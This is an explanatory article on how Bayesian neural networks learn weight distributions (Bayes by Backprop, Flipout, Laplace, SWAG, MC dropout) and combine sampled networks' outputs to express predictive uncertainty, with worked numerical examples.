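# How Bayesian Neural Networks Use Sampled Weights and Voting to Express Predictive Uncertainty

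## Why a network's weights are given a probability distribution

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets, whereas an ordinary network has one fixed value for each weight. The usual reason for using a distribution is that an ordinary network can give a wrong answer a high probability, so the people who rely on it get no warning. To make a prediction, a program draws several complete sets of weights from the distribution, runs each resulting network on the same input and combines the outputs into one prediction. The differences between the outputs give a measure of how well the training data determine the answer. *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Jospin, Laga and colleagues, 2020) lists uses in fields including medicine, aviation, civil engineering and astronomy.

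### The output of a single network

A network is a function of two things: an input x (the pixels of an image, say) and the full list of weights w. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces a set of scores. In classification, the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If f_c is the score for class c, then

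p(y = c | x, w) = exp(f_c) / Σ_k exp(f_k)

so that scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. In regression, where the answer is a number such as a temperature, the output is a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean and a noise level. The noise level may be one constant for all inputs. Alternatively the network computes it for each input through a second output, a design that Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of university lecture notes, calls the two-head architecture.

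An ordinary network therefore already outputs a distribution over answers, but that distribution holds for one particular set of weights, w. The usual training method searches for the weights that make the training labels most probable, often with a penalty on large weights, and discards every other candidate. Training the same architecture twice from different random starting values gives two different sets of weights, and both may fit the training data equally well. The two networks then give nearly the same outputs on the training inputs but may disagree on an input unlike any of those. Someone who has only one of them might see a softmax probability of 0.95 without knowing that the other would have given 0.30.

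Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015) plotted this effect on a small regression problem in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*. They fitted an ordinary network and a Bayesian one to noisy points from a wavy curve, leaving parts of the input range without data. In those empty regions, the ordinary network's noise level fell to zero around one continuation of the curve, although many others were compatible with the same points. The Bayesian network's interquartile range, which contains the middle half of its predictions, grew wider there. This is a single one-dimensional example without a score, so it illustrates the failure but doesn't show how common it is.

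### Prior, likelihood and exact posterior

Bayesian statistics treats the weights w as an unknown quantity and gives every possible setting of them a probability.

The prior, p(w), is the distribution over weights before any training data come in. A common choice is an independent Gaussian centred on zero for each weight. The likelihood, p(D | w), is the probability of the labels in the training set D according to the network with weights w. For independent examples it is the product of the probabilities that the network gives to the correct labels: a network that gives 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 to three correct labels has a likelihood of 0.36. Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the exact posterior, the distribution over weights after training data:

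p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The denominator, called the evidence, is the likelihood averaged over the prior, p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw. Dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to one.

The prior draws the most criticism, because nobody has a considered opinion about the value of an individual weight. Neal (1994), in *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, conceded that a prior over network parameters "has no obvious relation to our prior knowledge". He therefore studied what a prior implies about the functions that a network computes. As the network grows, some priors converge to Gaussian processes, which are well-understood distributions over functions. The choice of prior also affects accuracy. Blundell and colleagues trained a network of 2.4 million weights on handwritten digits and got a test error of 2.04% with a plain Gaussian prior and 1.32% with a prior that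 mixes a wide and a narrow Gaussian.

Ordinary training also uses a prior, though people seldom call it that. The common penalty on squared weights (weight decay) is mathematically equivalent to a Gaussian prior, and training with it amounts to searching for the single most probable w under the posterior. An ordinary network and a Bayesian one can therefore share the same architecture, prior and likelihood, but the engineer keeps the whole posterior for the Bayesian network and only its peak for the ordinary one.

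### The predictive integral

With the whole posterior available, the prediction for a new input x is

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

The predicted probability of an answer y is a weighted average over all possible networks of the chosen architecture. The probability each network gives to y counts in proportion to how probable that network is given the training data.

Suppose a network that classifies scans as malignant or benign has only three possible settings of its weights, and the prior gives each setting a probability of one third.

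| Weights | Likelihood of the training labels | Posterior probability | Probability of "malignant" for the new scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.020 | 0.4 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.020 | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.010 | 0.2 | 0.50 |

The predictive probability is 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.60. Setting C fits the data half as well as A or B but still contributes to the average, with a weight of 0.2. Ordinary training would return either A or B, since they fit equally well, and the doctor would see 0.95 or 0.30 depending on the random start.

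A formula gives the integral exactly for a few models, such as Bayesian linear regression, but no such formula exists for neural networks. Brute force is also infeasible. The smallest digit classifier in the experiments of Blundell and colleagues had about 500,000 weights, so trying only ten values for each would mean running 10^500,000 networks. Computing the evidence requires a sum over the same space. Jospin and colleagues describe the posterior as high-dimensional and highly non-convex, which rules out the standard methods of sampling from it.

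### A learned Gaussian and S draws

Two main methods approximate the posterior distribution over a network's weights. Markov chain Monte Carlo moves step by step through the space of weights, visiting each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions and finds the member closest to the posterior. The standard choice in variational inference is a Gaussian, q(w), in which the weights are independent and each has its own learned mean μ and standard deviation σ. Training adjusts all the means and standard deviations together, using the same kind of gradient steps that train an ordinary network.

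The integral over q(w) has no formula either. Graves, in *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks*, admitted that it may look perverse to replace one intractable integral with another. His point was that q(w) is much easier to draw from. Any computer can generate Gaussian random numbers, and one such number per weight yields a weight instantiation, a complete set of concrete values. Fixing the weights to these values gives an ordinary network, here called a sampled network. With S instantiations w_1, …, w_S the prediction becomes

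p(y | x, D) ≈ ∫ p(y | x, w) q(w) dw ≈ (1/S) Σ_s p(y | x, w_s)

The average on the right treats every draw equally because more probable weight settings already appear more often among the draws. Multiplying by their probability would count it twice.

Each ≈ sign introduces a different error. The one on the right is Monte Carlo error, which comes from averaging over S sampled networks instead of all possible networks, and it shrinks as S grows. The one on the left depends on how well an independent Gaussian approximates the exact posterior, and more draws do not reduce it. Raising S from 10 to 1,000 therefore gives a more precise estimate of the prediction under q(w), but that prediction may still differ noticeably from the one under the exact posterior.

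The whole procedure runs as follows.

1. Choose the architecture, the form of the output and the prior, then learn a mean and a standard deviation for every weight from the training data.
2. Draw S weight instantiations from the learned Gaussian. Each one defines a sampled network.
3. Run all S sampled networks on the same input and combine their outputs, in classification usually by averaging the class probabilities.
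4. Measure the spread, that is, how much the individual outputs differ on this input.
5. Decide whether S is large enough, by checking how much the results change from one set of draws to another.
6. Compare the stated probabilities with what actually happens on data that played no part in training, before anyone relies on them.

Jospin and colleagues write steps 2 and 3 as a short loop that stores every sampled output and computes summaries only afterwards. Storing the outputs matters because their spread cannot be recovered from the average alone. The method needs about twice as many learned numbers as an ordinary network, and it runs the network S times for each prediction instead of once.

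### Entropy and two kinds of uncertainty

To say how uncertain a prediction is, researchers need a number that summarises a whole distribution. The most common one is entropy. For class probabilities p_1, …, p_K it is

H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

in bits if the logarithm has base 2, and in nats if it is the natural logarithm. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has zero. With ten classes the maximum is about 3.3 bits, when all ten are equally probable.

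Two predictions can have the same entropy even when their uncertainty comes from different sources. Suppose one coin is known to be fair, and another comes from a drawer with equal numbers of two types, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands tails 90% of the time. Before any toss, both coins have a 0.5 probability of heads and an entropy of 1 bit. If each coin is tossed once and lands heads, the prediction for the fair coin does not change. For the coin from the drawer, the probability that it is the type that favors heads rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The probability of heads on its next toss becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, with an entropy of 0.68 bits. After nine heads and one tail in total, its type is practically certain, the probability of heads is 0.9, and the entropy is 0.47 bits, which further tosses will not lower.

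Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself. It accounts for all of the uncertainty about the fair coin and the last 0.47 bits for the other coin. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model, and more data can remove it. In a neural network, the weights correspond to the coin's type. The output distribution p(y | x, w) represents the aleatoric part, and the posterior p(w | D) represents the epistemic part. Valdenegro-Toro lists sensor noise and disagreement among labelers as aleatoric sources. His examples of epistemic sources include small training sets and rare classes, as when a classifier has seen a hundred dogs and one cat.

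Agreement among the sampled networks indicates low epistemic uncertainty, but not necessarily low total uncertainty. If every sampled network outputs 0.5, they agree perfectly, but the outcome is still as unpredictable as a coin toss. Valdenegro-Toro also counts a wrongly chosen model as a source of epistemic uncertainty. A distribution over weights does not cover this source because it includes only the networks that one architecture can express. If the truth lies outside that set, all the sampled networks may agree on a wrong answer.

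### Origins of the method

*The Language of Uncertainty*, a chapter of Yarin Gal's doctoral thesis, traces the idea of giving weights a probability distribution to work at AT&T Bell Laboratories in the late 1980s. There, Tishby, Levin and Solla defined a prior over network weights and showed that Bayes' rule could in theory be used to update it from data. MacKay (1992), in *The evidence framework applied to classification networks*, argued that a classifier's output should be an average over the posterior. He approximated this average by moderating the outputs of the most probable network, which improved performance, but he relied on a Gaussian fitted around one trained solution. Neal, in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Dynamics*, proposed instead to average many networks sampled from the posterior itself. His thesis developed the Markov chain method for doing so, which scales poorly because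 it needs the entire training set at each step. The practice of learning a Gaussian for each weight came separately, from information theory. In 1993 Hinton and van Camp, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, gave every weight its own mean and variance to limit the information in the weights, but their exact calculation worked only for networks with one hidden layer and linear outputs. In 2011 Graves replaced the exact calculation with random sampling, which made the method usable for most kinds of network, although he found that the single most probable set of weights worked well enough for predictions. Blundell and colleagues then removed a bias from his training gradients, allowed priors other than Gaussians, and used the sampled networks to express uncertainty in predictions.

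## Learning the weight distribution and drawing networks from it

Blundell and colleagues named their training method Bayes by Backprop, after backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing how a network's error changes with each weight. Each training step draws a set of weights from the learned Gaussian, measures how well the resulting network fits the data, and adjusts every weight's mean μ and standard deviation σ.

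### The cost that training minimises

Training should bring the learned Gaussian q(w) as close as possible to the exact posterior. The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio of the two probabilities over draws from the first distribution:

KL[q(w) || p(w | D)] = E_q[log q(w) − log p(w | D)]

E_q stands for the average over draws from q. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Nobody can compute it directly, because it contains the exact posterior. Bayes' rule, however, gives log p(w | D) = log p(D | w) + log p(w) − log p(D), and substituting this turns the divergence into

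KL[q(w) || p(w)] − E_q[log p(D | w)] + log p(D)

The last term, the log of the evidence, is unknown, but it doesn't depend on μ or σ, so training can ignore it. The first two terms are the cost:

F = KL[q(w) || p(w)] − E_q[log p(D | w)]

Much software reports −F, which is called the evidence lower bound (ELBO) because it can never exceed log p(D). Lowering F by one nat brings q one nat closer to the exact posterior, but F alone doesn't show how large the remaining gap is, since log p(D) is unknown.

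The second term of F, the likelihood cost, is low when networks drawn from q give the correct labels a high probability. Minimizing it alone would put all of q's probability on the single best-fitting set of weights, with every σ at zero, which would give an ordinary network. The first term, the complexity cost, is low when q is close to the prior. Minimizing it alone would make q equal to the prior, whatever the data. When both terms are minimized together, a weight whose exact value matters to the fit gets a small σ, and the distribution of a weight that hardly affects the predictions moves back towards the prior.

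If the prior for each weight is a Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ_p, the complexity cost has an exact formula, a sum over all weights of

log(σ_p / σ) + (σ² + μ²) / (2σ_p²) − 1/2

The μ² term is ordinary weight decay. The logarithm grows without limit as σ approaches zero, so it keeps the distribution from collapsing to a point. A weight with μ = 0.8 and σ = 0.3, under a prior with σ_p = 1, adds a penalty of 1.20 + 0.37 − 0.50 = 1.07 nats.

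### One draw and its gradient

To draw a weight, the program takes a random number ε from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then scales and shifts it:

w = μ + σ ∘ ε

The symbol ∘ means that each weight's σ is multiplied by that weight's own ε. For the weight with μ = 0.8 and σ = 0.3, the values ε = −1.2, 0.4 and 1.5 give weights of 0.44, 0.92 and 1.25. These are three draws of the same weight, whereas drawing a whole network takes one ε for every weight.

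A standard deviation has to be positive, but gradient descent could push σ below zero if it updated σ directly. The program therefore stores an unrestricted number ρ and computes σ = log(1 + exp ρ), which is positive for every ρ. For example, ρ = 0 gives σ = 0.69, ρ = −1.05 gives σ = 0.30, and ρ = −5 gives σ = 0.0067.

Writing the draw as w = μ + σε also makes training possible. All the randomness is in ε, which doesn't depend on μ or σ, so once ε has a value, w is an ordinary function of μ and σ that can be differentiated. Raising μ by 0.01 raises w by 0.01, and raising σ by 0.01 raises w by 0.01ε. The chain rule then carries the gradient from the network's error through w to μ and σ. This is the reparameterisation trick. If a random number generator returned w directly, there would be no formula to differentiate. Blundell and colleagues proved that the gradient obtained with the trick is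 unbiased, meaning that its average over many draws approaches the gradient of F.

For a single draw, the estimate of the cost is f = log q(w) − log p(w) − log p(D | w). The gradients are

Δμ = ∂f/∂w + ∂f/∂μ

Δρ = (∂f/∂w) · ε / (1 + exp(−ρ)) + ∂f/∂ρ

and the program replaces μ by μ − αΔμ and ρ by ρ − αΔρ, where α is the learning rate. Backpropagation supplies ∂f/∂w just as it does for an ordinary network, so the extra work per step is small.

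In a made-up example with one weight, let μ = 0.80, σ = 0.30 and the likelihood cost be 5(w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1 and has slope 10(w − 1). At the three draws 0.44, 0.92 and 1.25, the slopes are −5.6, −0.8 and 2.5. Their average is −1.3, so the likelihood cost favours raising μ towards 1. The gradient for σ multiplies each slope by its ε, giving 6.72, −0.32 and 3.75, with an average of about 3.4 (over endlessly many draws it would be 3.0). This positive gradient favours a smaller σ, because draws far from the mean on either side tend to fit worse. The complexity cost has a gradient of σ − 1/σ = −3.03, which nearly cancels the long-run average of 3.0, so σ is already close to its best value. The mean still has to move from 0.80 to 0.91, where the likelihood cost, which favours 1, balances the prior, which favours 0. Here the exact posterior is itself a Gaussian with those values.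 Real networks have costs with more complicated shapes, and their weights depend on one another.

### Sharing the KL term among minibatches

Training usually splits the data into M minibatches and updates the weight distribution after each one. The likelihood cost is a sum over examples, so it can be divided among the minibatches, but the complexity cost doesn't depend on the data and appears only once in F. Graves proposed adding 1/M of the complexity cost to each minibatch's likelihood cost, so that the minibatch costs sum to F over one pass through the data.

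This factor is easy to leave out, and the effect is large. With 50,000 examples in minibatches of 128, M is 391, so the KL term would be counted 391 times instead of once. If the software reports the average loss per example rather than the sum, the KL term needs to be divided by the number of training examples instead, here 50,000.

Blundell and colleagues preferred to divide the complexity cost unevenly, giving minibatch i the share 2^(M−i) / (2^M − 1). The first minibatch gets half, the second a quarter, and the first ten together 99.9%, so later updates depend almost entirely on the data. They argued that this helps most at the beginning of learning, when the data have hardly changed the weights.

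### The prior and the results on handwritten digits

The mixture prior that gave Blundell and colleagues their lower error on handwritten digits combines two Gaussians, both centred on zero:

p(w) = π N(0, σ_1²) + (1 − π) N(0, σ_2²)

"Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks" reports results for standard deviations between 0.14 and 1 for the wide part of the prior (σ_1) and between 0.0003 and 0.0025 for the narrow part (σ_2). The narrow part holds most weights very close to zero, and the wide part lets some grow large. The complexity cost has no exact formula with this prior, so the program estimates it from the same weight draws used for the likelihood cost. For priors that allow both calculations, the paper reports that the estimate performed no better or worse than the formula.

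They tested the method in 2015 on MNIST, a standard set of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits, using networks with two hidden layers. They trained on 50,000 images, used another 10,000 to choose settings such as the learning rate, and measured the error on a final 10,000.

| Training method | 400 units per layer | 800 units | 1,200 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 1.83% | 1.84% | 1.88% |
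| Dropout | 1.51% | 1.33% | 1.36% |
| Bayes by Backprop, Gaussian prior | 1.82% | 1.99% | 2.04% |
| Bayes by Backprop, scale-mixture prior | 1.36% | 1.34% | 1.32% |

Dropout, the strongest competing method, switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. At 1,200 units, its error differs from that of the mixture prior by 0.04 percentage points, or four images, which is too few to rank the two. The mixture and Gaussian priors differ by 72 images. Both Bayesian versions use the same algorithm and the same kind of q(w), so whether the method did better or worse than plain training depended on the prior. The Gaussian prior also did worse as the network grew.

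A likely reason is the size of the complexity cost. If each of 2.4 million weights added 1.07 nats, as in the example above, the total would be about 2.6 million nats. A network that gives all ten digits equal probability has a likelihood cost of only 50,000 × log 10, or about 115,000 nats. Most weights' distributions must therefore stay very close to the prior. Under a single wide Gaussian prior, such a weight has a large σ and adds noise to the unit it feeds. The mixture's narrow part lets an unneeded weight stay near zero with almost no noise. In a pruning test that fits this account, Blundell and colleagues ranked a trained network's weights by |μ|/σ and set the lowest-ranked to zero. Removing 75% of the weights left the error at 1.24%, and removing 95% raised it only to 1.29%.

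Learning the prior's parameters by gradient descent as well gave worse results. The prior has few parameters, so it adapted quickly to the poor weights of early training and then kept the weights close to those values.

These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. MNIST is an easy task, and the experiment left out convolutions and image distortions, which were already known to improve results. Test error also counts only right and wrong answers, so it doesn't measure the quality of the predicted probabilities.

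### What must stay fixed within a draw

A weight instantiation defines a single function only if all its values stay fixed while the program uses it. Each weight must keep its value wherever the network reuses it, at every position in an image for a convolutional filter and at every time step in a recurrent network. It must also keep that value from one input to the next. For example, in the network y = wx, with the single weight from the earlier example, the draw w = 0.44 gives 0.44 at x = 1 and 0.88 at x = 2, and both points lie on the line y = 0.44x. If the program draws a new weight for each input, it might use 0.44 at x = 1 and 1.25 at x = 2, which gives outputs of 0.44 and 2.50 that no single value of w can produce.

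Both procedures give the same distribution at any single input. At x = 2, for example, the outputs have mean 1.6 and standard deviation 0.6 either way. The procedures differ when two inputs are considered together. With a single shared w, the sum of the outputs at x = 1 and x = 2 is 3w, which has a standard deviation of 0.9, while fresh noise for each input gives 0.67. The difference between the two outputs is w, which has a standard deviation of 0.3, while fresh noise again gives 0.67. Fresh noise therefore understates the uncertainty of the sum and overstates the uncertainty of the difference.

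Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Testbed*, illustrate the same point with a fair coin and one that always lands on the same side, heads or tails with equal probability. As in the earlier coin example, both have a 0.5 chance of heads on the next toss. Over two tosses, the fair coin gives each of the four sequences a probability of 0.25, while the other gives 0.5 to two heads and 0.5 to two tails. A probability for several outcomes at once is a joint prediction. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) sets out how to make one from random draws: multiply the probabilities within each draw, then average over the draws. For two inputs and S sampled networks this gives

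p(y_1, y_2) ≈ (1/S) Σ_s p(y_1 | x_1, w_s) p(y_2 | x_2, w_s)

Suppose one sampled network gives "malignant" a probability of 0.9 on each of two scans, and another gives 0.1 on each. Averaged over the two networks, the probability that both scans are malignant is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41. Averaging the networks' probabilities for each scan first and then multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which treats the errors on the two scans as independent.

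Correlations between a network's errors matter, for example, when a program picks several unlabelled images for a person to label. If two images are near duplicates, the network tends to make similar errors on both, so the second label adds little. *BatchBALD* (Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal, 2019) therefore scores whole groups of images, using dropout as the source of randomness. It keeps the same units switched off for all inputs while scoring a group, but not during training or when scoring images one at a time, where fresh noise does no harm. Wang (2020) argues in *Beyond Marginal Uncertainty* that correlations between predictions are often more useful than the uncertainty at each input, and proposes tests that measure these correlations directly.

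Keeping the draw fixed is necessary for good joint predictions, but it doesn't guarantee them. Osband and colleagues generated random classification problems with two-dimensional inputs and scored several methods on predicting ten labels at once (lower is better). A well-tuned ordinary network scored 1.367 and Bayes by Backprop 1.375, while a Markov chain method that samples weights during training scored 0.947. On single labels, the ordinary network and Bayes by Backprop tied at 0.129. In this test, drawing networks from the learned Gaussian captured how errors are related no better than one ordinary network did. The problems are small and artificial, but a method's failure on them gives little reason to expect it to do better on harder ones.

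### Cheaper noise during training

A single shared draw is right for joint predictions, but it slows training. All the examples in a minibatch then see the same ε, so the errors in their gradients point in similar directions and don't average out. Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, showed that for a minibatch of B examples the variance of the estimated likelihood cost is proportional to

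(1/B) Var[L_i] + ((B − 1)/B) Cov[L_i, L_j]

where L_i is the log-likelihood of example i. The first part shrinks as the minibatch grows, but the second does not. A separate weight draw for each example would make the covariance zero, at a high price. A layer that connects 1,000 units to 1,000 others would need a million random numbers per example, and the computer could no longer process the minibatch as one fast matrix multiplication.

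Kingma and colleagues avoid this by drawing the sums that enter each unit in place of the weights. A sum of independent Gaussian variables is itself Gaussian. If a unit receives inputs a_i through weights with means μ_i and standard deviations σ_i, its total input b has mean γ and variance δ:

γ = Σ_i a_i μ_i,  δ = Σ_i a_i² σ_i²,  b = γ + √δ · ζ

with ζ a standard Gaussian number. For inputs 1 and 2, means 0.8 and −0.5, and standard deviations 0.3 and 0.1, this gives γ = −0.2 and δ = 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13, so b is −0.2 plus 0.36 times a random number. The layer now needs 1,000 random numbers per example, one for each receiving unit. This is local reparameterisation. In the authors' digit experiment, a pass through the training data took 7.4 seconds, against 1,635 seconds with separate weight draws. The gradients were also less noisy. For the top layer after ten passes, their variance was 7,800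 with local reparameterisation, 14,000 with a separate weight draw per example and 49,000 with one shared draw.

*Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) points out that this procedure never draws any weights, so there is no sampled set of weights to reuse for the next input. For one input to a fully connected network, the outputs have exactly the same distribution as if the weights had been drawn. But the noise is fresh for each input, so joint predictions for several inputs require drawing weights.

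In convolutional layers, drawing outputs instead of weights gives the wrong distribution even for a single input. A convolutional layer slides one small filter across the image, so one draw of the filter shifts the outputs at all positions together. Drawing each output separately from its own γ and δ makes the shifts independent, as though the layer had a different filter at every position. If the next layer averages 100 positions with identical inputs, a shared filter makes the average vary as much as any single position does. Independent noise makes the average's standard deviation ten times smaller, which understates the uncertainty. *Uncertainty Estimations by Softplus normalization in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) nevertheless applies the trick to convolutions for speed. *A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) deliberately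 draws a separate filter at each position, because its method for computing gradients is simplest when the outputs are independent. Both approaches can train a network, but the resulting model no longer has a single uncertain filter.

Wen, Vicol and colleagues (2018), in *Flipout*, found a method that does work with convolutions and recurrent networks. The program draws one set of deviations from the mean for the whole minibatch, ΔW, and then flips the signs of these deviations differently for each example n:

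ΔW_n = ΔW ∘ (r_n s_nᵀ)

Here r_n and s_n are lists of random +1s and −1s, and together they have one entry for each input and output unit of the layer. For the weight with mean 0.8, a shared deviation of −0.36 gives 0.44 for about half of the examples and 1.16 for the rest. A Gaussian is symmetric around its mean, so flipping a deviation's sign doesn't change its probability, and each example still gets a draw from q(w). The 1,000 × 1,000 layer needs 2,000 signs per example instead of a million new random numbers. The gradients stay unbiased and become almost uncorrelated.

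Each Flipout step takes about twice as much computation as a step with shared noise, because it needs two matrix multiplications. Flipout has little benefit on small minibatches. With shared noise, the variance of the gradient stopped falling once minibatches reached somewhere between 100 and 1,000 examples, but with Flipout it kept falling in inverse proportion to minibatch size up to about 8,000, the largest size tested. On minibatches of 8,192, Bayes by Backprop took about a third as many steps with Flipout as with shared noise, which made training 1.5 times faster overall. If a Flipout layer keeps flipping signs at prediction time, each input in a batch gets its own sampled network, so joint predictions require the same signs for all inputs.

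### Draws from other sources

Bayes by Backprop changes how a network trains. Several other methods get their draws from ordinary training, sometimes from a network that already exists.

The Laplace approximation measures how sharply the training cost curves upwards around a network's trained weights w*. It then uses a Gaussian centred on w*, whose covariance is the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the cost. In the one-weight example, the data contribute a curvature of 10 and the prior 1, so the variance is 1/11 and σ is 0.30, the same as before. With real networks the two methods differ, because the Laplace approximation uses the curvature at a single point, whereas training q(w) averages the cost over the whole distribution. The full Hessian of a network with 2.4 million weights has nearly six trillion entries, so in practice people keep only its diagonal, approximate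 it layer by layer, or treat only the last layer's weights as uncertain.

*Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) warns that drawing weights from this Gaussian can give poor predictions. It cites earlier work that explains this by a mismatch between the usual approximations of the Hessian and the predictions of the full network. The suggested remedy is to predict with a linearised network, which replaces the output with its straight-line approximation around w*. The problem doesn't arise if only the last layer is uncertain, since the scores are already linear in its weights. *BALD-SAM* (2026), a method for interactive image segmentation, draws only the final-layer weights from such a Gaussian, and software such as *laplax* (2025) adds the Laplace approximation to existing networks.

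SWAG, short for Stochastic Weight Averaging-Gaussian, comes from Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*. They noted that variational methods are hard to train on large architectures such as deep residual networks. SWAG continues ordinary training from a trained network with a high, constant learning rate, so that the weights keep wandering around a region of good solutions. It records their average w̄, their variances (the diagonal matrix Σ_diag) and the last K deviations from the running average, stored as the columns of a matrix D. A draw is then

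w = w̄ + (1/√2) Σ_diag^(1/2) z_1 + (1/√(2(K − 1))) D z_2

where z_1 holds one standard Gaussian number per weight and z_2 only K of them. The last term moves many weights together, which a Gaussian with independent weights cannot do. If the network uses batch normalisation, which rescales activations with averages stored during training, those averages no longer fit the newly drawn weights. Maddox and colleagues therefore recompute them after each draw. *Bayesian E(3)-Equivariant Interatomic Potential with Iterative Restratification of Many-body Message Passing* (2025) describes the use of SWAG draws with a model of how atoms interact.

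Dropout is the easiest source of sampled networks. Engineers normally switch it off after training, but Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, leave it on, run the network several times with different units switched off and average the results. Switching off a unit has the same effect as setting its outgoing weights to zero, so each pattern of switched-off units defines a sampled network. They showed that training with dropout can count as approximate Bayesian inference in a related model, a deep Gaussian process. Any network trained with dropout can therefore be sampled without retraining. Each weight is either kept or set to zero, rather than drawn from a learned Gaussian, and how widely the draws vary depends heavily on the dropout rate, which engineers usually pick by hand. Standard dropout also picks a new pattern for every input, so joint predictions require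 using the same pattern for all the inputs in a run.

### Signs of a failed fit

Training can fail without an error message, and the program will still draw networks. An engineer can detect most failures by logging the two parts of the loss separately and comparing the values of σ before and after training.

A common failure is that σ stays near its starting value. Engineers often start ρ at a very negative number so that the network initially trains almost like an ordinary one. At ρ = −8, σ is 0.0003, and the factor 1/(1 + exp(−ρ)) in the update shrinks the data's influence on ρ to about the same size. The complexity cost still pushes ρ up, with a gradient of about 1 per pass through the data. At a learning rate of 0.001, plain gradient descent then raises ρ by about 0.001 per pass and would need some 7,000 passes to reach −1. Optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each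 parameter, move ρ much faster. If σ stays this small, the sampled networks are nearly identical and agree on every input, including inputs unlike any in the training data, and a user could easily mistake that agreement for confidence.

In the opposite failure, the KL term outweighs the data term. The KL divergence falls almost to zero, the means gather around zero, each σ settles near σ_p, and training accuracy stays close to chance. The first possible cause to check is code that doesn't divide the KL term by the number of minibatches. If the code already divides it, the network may have too many weights for the amount of data, or a badly chosen prior. Many people then scale the KL term down further, which produces a "cold posterior". Kingma and colleagues divided the KL term by 3 in a version of dropout with learned noise, and this seemed to prevent underfitting.

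A third check is to run the network with every weight set to its mean. If that network is accurate and the sampled networks are much less accurate, the learned noise is too large.

Sometimes the loss becomes erratic or grows to infinity. Valdenegro-Toro warns that Bayes by Backprop often fails to converge on large models, and that even Flipout doesn't always solve this. Averaging several draws per step steadies the loss but requires more computation. Another option is to give distributions to only some layers, or in the simplest case, only the output layer. This makes the network faster and training more stable, though in his experience the uncertainty estimates get worse as fewer layers have distributions.

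## Combining the sampled networks' outputs

Running S sampled networks on one input produces S sets of class probabilities, which the program combines into a single prediction. It can average the probabilities (the soft vote), average the logits (the scores before the softmax), or count how many networks rank each class first (the hard vote). These rules often pick the same class but give it different probabilities, and only the soft vote estimates the predictive integral.

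### Soft votes, logit averages and hard votes

For a class c, the three results are

soft vote: (1/S) Σ_s p(c | x, w_s)

logit average: entry c of softmax( (1/S) Σ_s f(x, w_s) )

hard vote: (number of networks that rank c first) / S

After a soft vote, Jospin and colleagues take the class with the highest average as the final answer.

Suppose three networks give class A the probabilities 0.51, 0.51 and 0.05, and class B the rest. With two classes, the logit is log(p / (1 − p)), the difference between the two classes' scores.

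| Rule | Calculation | Result for A | Class picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard vote | 2 networks out of 3 | 0.67 | A |
| Soft vote | (0.51 + 0.51 + 0.05) / 3 | 0.36 | B |
| Logit average | logits 0.04, 0.04, −2.94, with mean −0.95 | 0.28 | B |

Two of the three networks rank A first by a very small margin, so the hard vote picks A. The soft vote picks B because the third network gives B a probability of 0.95. Averaging the logits also picks B, with more confidence than the soft vote.

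These differences remain however many networks are sampled. Each w_s is drawn from q(w), so the expected value of p(c | x, w_s) is ∫ p(c | x, w) q(w) dw. The soft vote therefore has this integral as its expected value for any S and approaches it as S grows. The hard vote instead approaches the probability that a network drawn from q(w) ranks c first, and the logit average approaches the softmax of the mean scores.

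The share of hard votes for a class is easy to misread as the probability of that class. If 100 networks each give class A a probability of 0.51, A receives every vote, even though each prediction is highly uncertain.

Averaging logits is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the networks' probabilities and rescaling them to add up to one. A geometric mean is close to zero whenever one of its factors is, so a single network can effectively rule out a class. If the third network gave A a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.05, the soft vote would fall only from 0.36 to 0.34, but the logit average would fall from 0.28 to 0.05. *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation* (Razafindralambo, Sun et al., 2026) compares averaging probabilities to a logical "or" and multiplying them to a logical "and".

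Geometric averaging can also shift probability to a class on which the networks agree. Suppose a scan is benign or shows one of two types of tumour. One network gives the three classes probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and another gives 0.50, 0.01 and 0.49. Both give a total probability of 0.50 to a tumour and disagree only about its type. The soft vote keeps "benign" at 0.50. The geometric means are 0.50, 0.07 and 0.07, and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises "benign" to 0.78, so the networks' disagreement about the type of tumour lowers the probability that there is one.

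### What the averaged prediction means

The averaged prediction is the probability that someone with the beliefs in q(w) should give to the outcome. In the three-network example, they see a two-thirds chance that A has probability 0.51 and a one-third chance that it has probability 0.05, so a ticket that pays one dollar if A occurs is worth 36 cents to them. If they paid 67 cents, to match A's share of the hard votes, they would expect to lose 31 cents.

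The average doesn't describe a typical network. None of the three networks outputs anything close to 0.36. If half of a large set output 0.95 and the other half 0.05, the average would be 0.5, though no network outputs a value near that.

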